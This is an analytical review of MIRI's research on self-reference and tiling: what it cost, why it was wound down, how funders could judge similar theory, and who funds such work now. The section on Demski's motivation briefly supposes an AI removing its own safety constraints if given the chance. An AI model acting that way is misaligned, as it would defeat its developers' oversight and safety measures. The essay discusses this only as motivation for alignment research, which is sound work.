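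MIRI's most confident account of its own results is *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), which lists conceptual progress that MIRI contributed to. The list begins with the idea that accidents with advanced AI are an important risk, and includes separate entries for logical induction, reflective oracles and new decision theories.

Tiling has a smaller place in Soares's 2018 account. He listed the Löbian obstacle as an early statement of a problem, and the κ method and Fallenstein and Kumar's work among "many smaller results". He also included an informal ancestor of tiling, the argument that Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't now want people to die. An agent that cares about consequences should by default preserve its goals in the same way. Soares credited this argument with helping to show that safe AI is possible at least in theory. He therefore gave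 the informal argument more credit than the formal work on tiling.

By then MIRI had put much of its effort into its engineering programme, which sought more transparent AI. Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected this research to end soon. Two years later, neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that the research was too slow for alignment researchers, who were working to a deadline.

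This was not a verdict on agent foundations, where research continued in parallel. MIRI described two new theories as its most interesting public work of 2020. One was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. The other was Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases in which the truth may not be among the reasoner's hypotheses.

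The failure is still some evidence against the deconfusion argument. Soares had presented the engineering programme as another attempt to reduce the same confusions, and said that anyone unexcited by logical inductors would probably be unexcited by it too. Although the programme had more staff than the earlier research and its researchers could test their intuitions by building software, its leaders did not think it was producing understanding fast enough. The details are private, so outsiders cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations is right.

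A MIRI employee described the organization's leaders, Soares and Yudkowsky, as discouraged in 2022. According to the employee, they felt that their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to work on. Various MIRI researchers were still pursuing the older programmes. The employee believed the leaders did think the research had "borne fruit", but too slowly to make the difference between humanity surviving and not. The employee said neither leader had checked this description.

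### Why MIRI withdrew

MIRI shifted its strategy towards policy and public communication in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. In the announcement, MIRI wrote that alignment research had made little progress relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected, and made it seem more likely that dangerous AI was close. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was nine years until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

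A footnote gives another reason besides the lack of time. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt to solve alignment at their current level of intelligence. They thought humanity should first find ways to enhance human minds, then leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

One MIRI staff member disagreed with the change, writing in another note that research was still MIRI's main strength in the medium and long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help it develop theory for safety standards. But this staff member was arguing for a new use of that expertise, and also wanted more experimental research.

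The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. MIRI had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that could receive donations through MIRI. It decided against both, while praising the team's "stellar work". One outsider had drafted an open letter against dropping the team, but after talking to its members concluded that they would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agenda than working inside an organisation that had lost hope in the team's work.

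Another commenter was puzzled that MIRI would stop supporting the research while now campaigning for a halt to advanced AI development, since the point of a halt is to gain time that such research could use. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations "in particular" to keep supporting it themselves. The employee personally thought it was better for the research to exist than not.

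This exchange suggests that lack of time was only part of the explanation. If time had been the only problem, agent foundations should have been an obvious thing to support during a long pause. In December 2024 MIRI still backed some alignment research, though by then it thought that extinction was extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended work on the most advanced AI.

Some people at MIRI are still proud of the research. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to wider discussions of agency among AI researchers. The employee was giving a personal opinion and defending MIRI's record to possible donors. Papers by outsiders that use MIRI's work on self-reference give this claim some support, but there are too few of them to show that the team's ideas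 became foundational.

### Why Demski carried on

Demski was on the team that MIRI disbanded. In August 2024, he wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and hadn't found new funding. He had spent much of the first half of the year on discussions about the team's future and then on applications. He now planned to mostly stop worrying about funding and get back to research.

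Later that year Demski looked for collaborators on tiling through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. He would not be paid, and he asked participants for ten hours a week from January to April 2025. He called tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach to theoretical AI safety, because it directly addresses how people could justifiably trust an AI system. If an AI would remove its own safety constraints given the chance, its developers are in effect fighting it, even if they never intend to let it modify itself. Demski wanted to find constraints that an AI would choose to keep.

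He did not dispute that progress was slow. He thought that tiling researchers were scarce partly because people expected powerful AI to arrive soon, and that realistic results were still a long way off. But he believed that a few people focusing on the problem could improve the theorems significantly, and that many results and ideas remained unpublished. That would make it unusually easy to add to the work, but it also means that much of what the earlier research achieved had never reached anyone else.

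Demski lost interest in one of the original ideas, tiling for agents that act on proofs, because results about probabilities seemed strong enough and their solutions looked less suspicious. He still thought reasoning related to Löb's theorem might be important for cooperation between agents.

His persistence is evidence that someone who knows the subject very well still thinks it is promising. That evidence is limited, because he has worked on these questions since 2012 and the people who lost interest had no reason to publish long explanations.

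### Wrong, too slow or overtaken

None of the researchers involved has said that the theorems were wrong or that self-trust was a confused thing to study. Demski came closest to admitting error when he moved away from agents that act on proofs. Soares raised the possibility of a flawed theory in 2020, but he was talking about the engineering programme.

The reason the researchers give most often is that the work was too slow. This is also the most comfortable reason for them to give, because they can blame the deadline instead of their ideas. But it is hard to accept as the full explanation, because MIRI refused to sponsor the team while campaigning for a pause that would have given the work more time. MIRI's leaders also seem to have concluded that people of present-day ability would not get far enough, however long they had.

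MIRI's leaders have never accepted that the success of deep learning made their questions irrelevant. Soares argued in 2018 that systems built on the usual principles would be too opaque to make safe. If he is right, a principled understanding of reasoning would be more valuable. The 2016 advisers, however, doubted that a theory of ideal reasoning would yield anything useful about such systems, and nobody has yet used one to produce such a result.

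Deep learning kept MIRI's understanding from being used in the way it had hoped. Soares had bet that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. MIRI gave up its own attempt at an alternative in 2020, and companies built the most capable systems with deep learning. Since the research was meant to influence designs before powerful AI arrived, being too slow and being overtaken were largely the same failure. Demski now hopes instead that researchers will agree on safety criteria that are then applied to commercial AI systems, perhaps through regulation.

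## What the record implies for funding similar research

### What the work cost

MIRI's tax filings give totals for the whole institute, so anyone who wants the price of its work on self-reference has to guess a share. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which summarizes the filings, lists expenses of \$0.70 million in 2013, \$0.95 million in 2014, \$1.65 million in 2015 and \$1.76 million in 2016. That makes about \$5.1 million for the years in which MIRI did most of its public work on the subject. (The last figure is a little below the \$2 million a year that Open Philanthropy gave as MIRI's budget in 2016.)

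Self-reference's share of MIRI's work seems to have fallen over time. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, four of that year's five workshops dealt at least partly with self-reference. Judging by the titles listed in MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), about six of the ten papers from 2013 concern tiling or the Löbian obstacle, compared with three of the fourteen from 2014. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) treats reasoning about successors as one of six research areas, although it puts reflective oracles and Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem under other headings.

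One third is a plausible average share for the wider subject of tiling, reflective oracles and programs that read each other's code, which puts its cost at about \$1.7 million. A share of 15 percent would make it \$0.8 million, and 50 percent would make it \$2.5 million. Tiling alone probably cost an amount near the bottom of that range.

MIRI grew from one full-time researcher in 2013 to six by the end of 2015, which comes to roughly 13 researcher-years over the four years, at close to \$400,000 each. At that rate, \$1.7 million paid for four or five years of one person's work. The price per year is high because it includes everything else MIRI did. At the end of 2013 it had four operations staff and one researcher, and in 2014 it published 54 interviews with experts. But the estimate leaves out time that MIRI didn't pay for. Several workshop participants worked at Google or were at universities,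 and most of MIRI's research associates were unpaid until 2015.

Spending after 2016 is much harder to divide by topic. MIRI spent \$7.7 million in 2020, its most expensive year between 2019 and 2023, but it kept most of its new research private, so outsiders can't tell how much went to questions about self-trust.

Well-defined pieces of the work could be cheap to fund. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, awarded \$36,750 for Ramana Kumar to study self-reference in the HOL proof checker with Fallenstein. Their paper on that subject was the one that impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewers.

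### How little one case can settle

Suppose, purely for illustration, that programmes like this one produce a result that outsiders use with probability 0.6 if the deconfusion argument is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. A funder who starts at even odds and sees one programme succeed should then think the argument 75 percent likely to be right:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.75$$

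If the programme fails, the funder should drop to 33 percent.

Both updates assume that the funder would have heard about the programme whether or not it succeeded. If people discuss only successful programmes, a funder who hears about one learns almost nothing, because it would have been a success under either hypothesis. In a more realistic, intermediate case, the argument's defenders look through ten independent programmes and present one that worked. The probability that they find at least one is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or almost 1, if the argument is right, and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, if it is wrong. Their example should raise the funder's confidence in the argument from 50 percent to 53.

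A funder who could see all ten would learn far more. Six successes out of ten would raise the probability to 98 percent, and two would lower it to about 3 percent. Soares's historical precedents don't include such a full set of outcomes, and a funder can't get one by studying MIRI more closely.

The tiling case avoids the simplest form of this selection, since people argue about it largely because it produced nothing practical. But the funder's estimate still depends on what counts as part of the programme. If the programme is only the work on tiling, it looks like a failure after more than a decade, and the estimate should be 33 percent. Including all MIRI's work on self-reference adds reflective oracles and cooperating programs, which outsiders do use, and raises the estimate to 75 percent, even though the theorems and citations haven't changed. Funders can prevent this only by fixing the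 programme's boundary before the results come in.

The 0.2 figure is also open to dispute. Capable mathematicians with four years and \$1.7 million will often produce something somebody uses, even if the confusion they started from didn't matter. If the chance of that were 0.4, a success would raise the funder's confidence only to 60 percent.

### Four funding positions

Even a sceptic can defend funding a little of this research. Dewey put the chance that mature agent foundations research would significantly help at about 10 percent, but he still wanted to support some of it because so few others would. Another reason was that MIRI could expand this research if it had more money, whereas other technical safety work had generally also taken a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time.

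Arguments from neglect and high stakes can justify almost anything. Suppose that \$1.7 million raised the chance of a mature theory by a tenth of a percentage point. With Dewey's 10 percent, the grant would break even if the help were worth \$17 billion, which is far less than the damage from the catastrophe the research was meant to prevent. Many eccentric proposals would pass the same test, so the calculation can't be used to choose between them.

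Dewey also argued that a small programme would show whether he had underestimated the research, and this argument holds up better. MIRI's programme did show a good deal about which results outsiders would use. But this took years, and MIRI's secrecy after 2018 denied funders some of the information they were paying for.

A second position is that funders should include such research in a portfolio. Rice and Manheim report that people who disagree about agent foundations widely agree that AI safety needs several approaches. In their summary, the strong case for agent foundations also requires that machine-learning safety research is unlikely to succeed. That would make the two complements, since agent foundations would be useful if machine-learning safety research failed.

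Agent foundations research is a less convincing hedge in the situation where a funder would need it, with companies building powerful AI by deep learning and the machine-learning methods for making it safe not working. That is close to the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisers thought agent foundations especially unlikely to help, so the hedge might fail. The portfolio argument also leaves open how much to spend. Tiling, decision theory and logical uncertainty all rest on the premise that a theory of ideal reasoning will help with real systems, so funding all three is closer to making one bet than three.

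Stricter funders might require an outside test, such as solving an open problem that people in another field already care about. The grain-of-truth problem is the best example from MIRI's work, because game theorists had posed it and could recognize a solution. But MIRI's researchers had developed reflective oracles before Jan Leike showed that the oracles solved the problem, so a funder who required an outside problem at the start would have rejected the work on reflective oracles.

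Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI in 2013, gave another reason for caution in that year's review. He had found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described, so he thought researchers could present the problems in terms academics would accept. But he also thought the people who made the most new progress were explicitly thinking about AI safety, and that others could "work all day" on closely related questions that were of no use for AI safety. MIRI had a stake in believing this, but if it is even partly true, requiring outside interest at the start would push researchers towards the nearest publishable question.

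These objections are weaker when the test comes at renewal, as with the 2017 grant that followed an expert's praise for logical induction. By then there was a result to judge, and the researchers had been free to find it in their own way. However, such praise alone would not generally have earned a lab a comparable sum, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017).

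The last position is that funders should prefer theory about AI systems that already exist. Part of the appeal is that such theory can address tools developers use now, such as the automated gates in Moser and colleagues' theorem. Shah's worry about long chains of inference is also weaker when few inferences separate the theory from a working system.

A theory developed in 2013 about the AI systems of the time could easily have described systems that nobody uses today. Researchers who are good at agent foundations may also be only average at theory about existing systems. When MIRI announced a machine-learning agenda in May 2016, Open Philanthropy hoped that it might rate this work more highly than agent foundations, but also thought MIRI might have less of an advantage over other groups in this area. A funder who wants theory about present systems would often do better to fund other researchers.

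MIRI's history best supports combining Dewey's position with the outside test. A funder can make a small initial grant on weak evidence, provided that a larger one depends on how outsiders judge the results.

### Terms for a grant

A grant agreement could ask researchers to name the indirect benefits they expect. MIRI did some of this without being asked. It wanted its 2013 workshops to find people to hire, introduce more researchers to its problems and make progress on those problems. At the end of the year, it judged that the workshops had found people to hire but had led to less independent research than Muehlhauser hoped. The 2015 review also compared results with expectations. MIRI made modest progress on reasoning about successors, as it had expected, but did better than expected on logical uncertainty and worse on designing AI that accepts correction.

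This was candid, but MIRI set the expectations and also judged whether it had met them, and an outsider would have trouble telling "modest" progress from "limited". Funders should ask for things that outsiders can count. By the end of 2013, for example, MIRI had judged 60 workshop applicants promising, and 23 of them had attended. The other 37 could have served as a comparison group, even if some came to later workshops. A funder could have required MIRI to report what both groups were doing five years later.

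Funding terms should specify the kinds of result that would count as success without naming particular results. Nobody in 2013 could have promised a solution to the grain-of-truth problem, but that solution would have fulfilled a promise of "a result that settles a question from another field." Tiling would still have fallen short of that promise.

If the funder had also required outside users by the end of 2018, tiling would have failed. Reflective oracles would have passed, because Leike, who was not on MIRI's staff, had used them by 2016. The work on cooperating programs would probably have failed, since its clearest outside uses date from 2022 or later. A ten-year deadline would have given more accurate results for all three, but few grants last that long.

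For the first two years, a funder can set an easier test by asking an outsider to restate the problem and explain what would count as solving it. MIRI might well have failed this test too. Muehlhauser wrote that the top researchers MIRI wanted to work with most often complained that its work was too informal, or too unclear to follow without more effort than they were willing to make. Researchers can fix these faults, and it is better to find them early.

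Open Philanthropy attached a loose stopping rule to its 2016 grant to MIRI. It expected to renew the grant the next year, but was unlikely to keep doing so two or three years later unless it saw a stronger case that MIRI's research was valuable. The review of logical induction provided that case within about a year. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given MIRI almost \$15 million.

This was a reasonable rule for an institute, but it put no pressure on tiling, because a success in one line of research protected the others and MIRI could spend general support on any of them. A separate rule for tiling would probably have ended its funding between 2016 and 2018. The field might then have missed Eisenstat's limited result and got the theorems of 2025 later, although Demski started that project unpaid. The money saved could have gone to logical uncertainty or more work on reflective oracles,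 which looked better at the time and still do.

The most useful funding condition might be a requirement to publish failures. MIRI often published its failures in its early years. The 2015 review reports that Garrabrant proposed and then revised a conjecture about proof length and counterfactuals, and that Eisenstat disproved both versions. It also reports that Taylor, Fallenstein and Christiano had found that reflective oracles can't readily be used to build a probabilistic logic that describes itself. Results like these save the next researcher months, and they let a funder see whether the researchers in a programme are learning anything.

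After 2018 fewer such reports appeared, and outsiders could learn little from the failure of the engineering programme. When researchers have reasons to keep their work private, a grant can include a provision for someone trusted by both the researchers and the funder to review it.

Sometimes results go unpublished only because writing them up is so much work, as seems to have happened with Soares's tiling solution. The 2013 tiling paper took about two months of a researcher's time, or roughly \$65,000 at MIRI's average cost. MIRI thought that was too much, and tried having Yudkowsky post rough ideas to a Facebook group for Robby Bensinger and others to turn into clear articles. A funder could hold back the last part of a grant until the researchers, or a hired writer, have written up what worked and what didn't. Of the four terms, this one is the least likely to stop good research early.

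### Who pays for theory now

Foundational research has more possible funders than it had in 2013. The largest new source is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with several governments, companies and charities. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first 60 grants and a total fund of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. AISI says individual grants can reach £1 million. At 2025 exchange rates, the fund is worth around twenty times the estimated cost of MIRI's work on self-reference.

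More than 800 applicants applied to the first round. The institute assessed each proposal for relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and the team's ability. It then worked with 101 shortlisted applicants on their budgets, plans and explanations of how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the proposals.

Abstract mathematics is well within the programme's scope. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a grant listing, ranks the programme's priorities from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, then computational complexity, then economic theory and game theory. One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues, who study how rules, incentives and information shape behaviour. They plan to examine, among other things, what happens when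 designers decide what an AI system remembers and forgets. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, for a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution. They will test it at a meaningful scale, and the results could publicly refute the theory.

A tiling proposal would have a mixed chance of funding from UK AISI. *Our priority research areas* gives the goals of preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and designing systems that don't attempt them. Research on constraints that an AI would choose to keep fits the second goal well. The 2013 version of the research would probably have struggled on feasibility and actionability, while work on programs that read each other's code would clearly fit under game theory. The institute says in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that many of its detailed questions concern debate and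 other ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, but it invites proposals on other problems. In a separate programme of 20 grants, UK AISI funded a project on fundamental improvements to AI decision theory, one of the fields most closely related to tiling.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that backs speculative research, is a partner in the Alignment Project and has its own Safeguarded AI programme. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* puts that programme at £59 million. By the same outlet's count, Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, spent around \$12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.)

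Smaller private funders have supported research closer to MIRI's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given MIRI nearly \$900,000 by June 2022, and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for Rice and Manheim's paper on the arguments for agent foundations. That paper clarified what the disagreement was about, which is a modest, checkable form of deconfusion.

All this weakens the argument from neglect, at least for theory in general. A proposal that the Alignment Project turns down may still lack funding, but someone has read it. Companies are still unlikely to fill every gap. Delaney and colleagues expected research on AI that is safe by design to progress slowly without money from governments, philanthropists or universities, because they saw no sign that companies would become much more interested in it.

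### When proofs are cheap

MIRI paid people to prove theorems, and AI systems can now do much of that work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

The prospect of AI systems proving theorems lowers the counterfactual value of paying people for proofs. For a theorem worth *b* a year, proving it now adds about 20*b* if somebody would otherwise have found it 20 years later, but only about *b* if an AI system would find it next year. One reviewer thought that only about 20 people in the world could have started Fallenstein and Kumar's project in 2015. A funder would now have much less reason to pay extra for such rare skills.

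Tools that made proofs easier to write and check would have helped MIRI's researchers. A model could have shortened the weeks of writing behind a paper like *Asymptotic Convergence*, and a proof checker would have caught gaps like the ones its reviewer found. Models could also have sped up the exchange between Garrabrant and Eisenstat, in which one proposed a definition or conjecture and the other looked for a counterexample. Much of the clarity in agent foundations came from exchanges like that.

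Proof was often the easy part of the tiling work. The first theorem of Demski and colleagues, Payor's result, and the cheating solution to the toy tiling problem all have very short proofs, and the doubts about them concern the definitions. With a capable theorem prover and a slightly wrong definition, a funder could get a hundred such solutions within a week. Counts of papers, which MIRI used in its annual reviews, would then be worthless as a measure of progress.

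So the value of a programme like MIRI's now depends more on whether its researchers choose good definitions and questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related ability by asking AI models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Most models did no better than chance. *TASTE* estimates that other researchers would agree 77 percent of the time.

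In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same motivating question, and the models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Models with this bias would be poor judges of foundational research, where the question itself may be the wrong one to ask. For example, a proposal to help a proof-based agent approve its successor could answer its question perfectly and still have little to do with any agent that people will build.

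The evidence is indirect, because all the proposals were for experiments and none involved choosing a definition. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals, but it too concerns whether a method is sound, a narrower question than whether a problem is worth solving.

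Human judgement in the same study was also unimpressive. Baig and colleagues found that researchers' first preferences agreed only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent after researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, counting only judgements they felt strongly confident about. It reached 77 percent on a final set of proposal pairs in which a researcher had given the two proposals clearly different scores. If experts disagree this much about experiments, a funder shouldn't put much weight on one expert's first impression of a new definition of trust.

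Funders could therefore move money from proving theorems to arguing about what should be proved. For a tiling project today, that might mean funding one or two researchers with access to a strong model, and paying a few critics from game theory or software verification to find cases where a definition holds but trust would still be foolish. The critics would cost far less than four or five researcher-years. MIRI built on the 2013 definitions without first having them tested this way.
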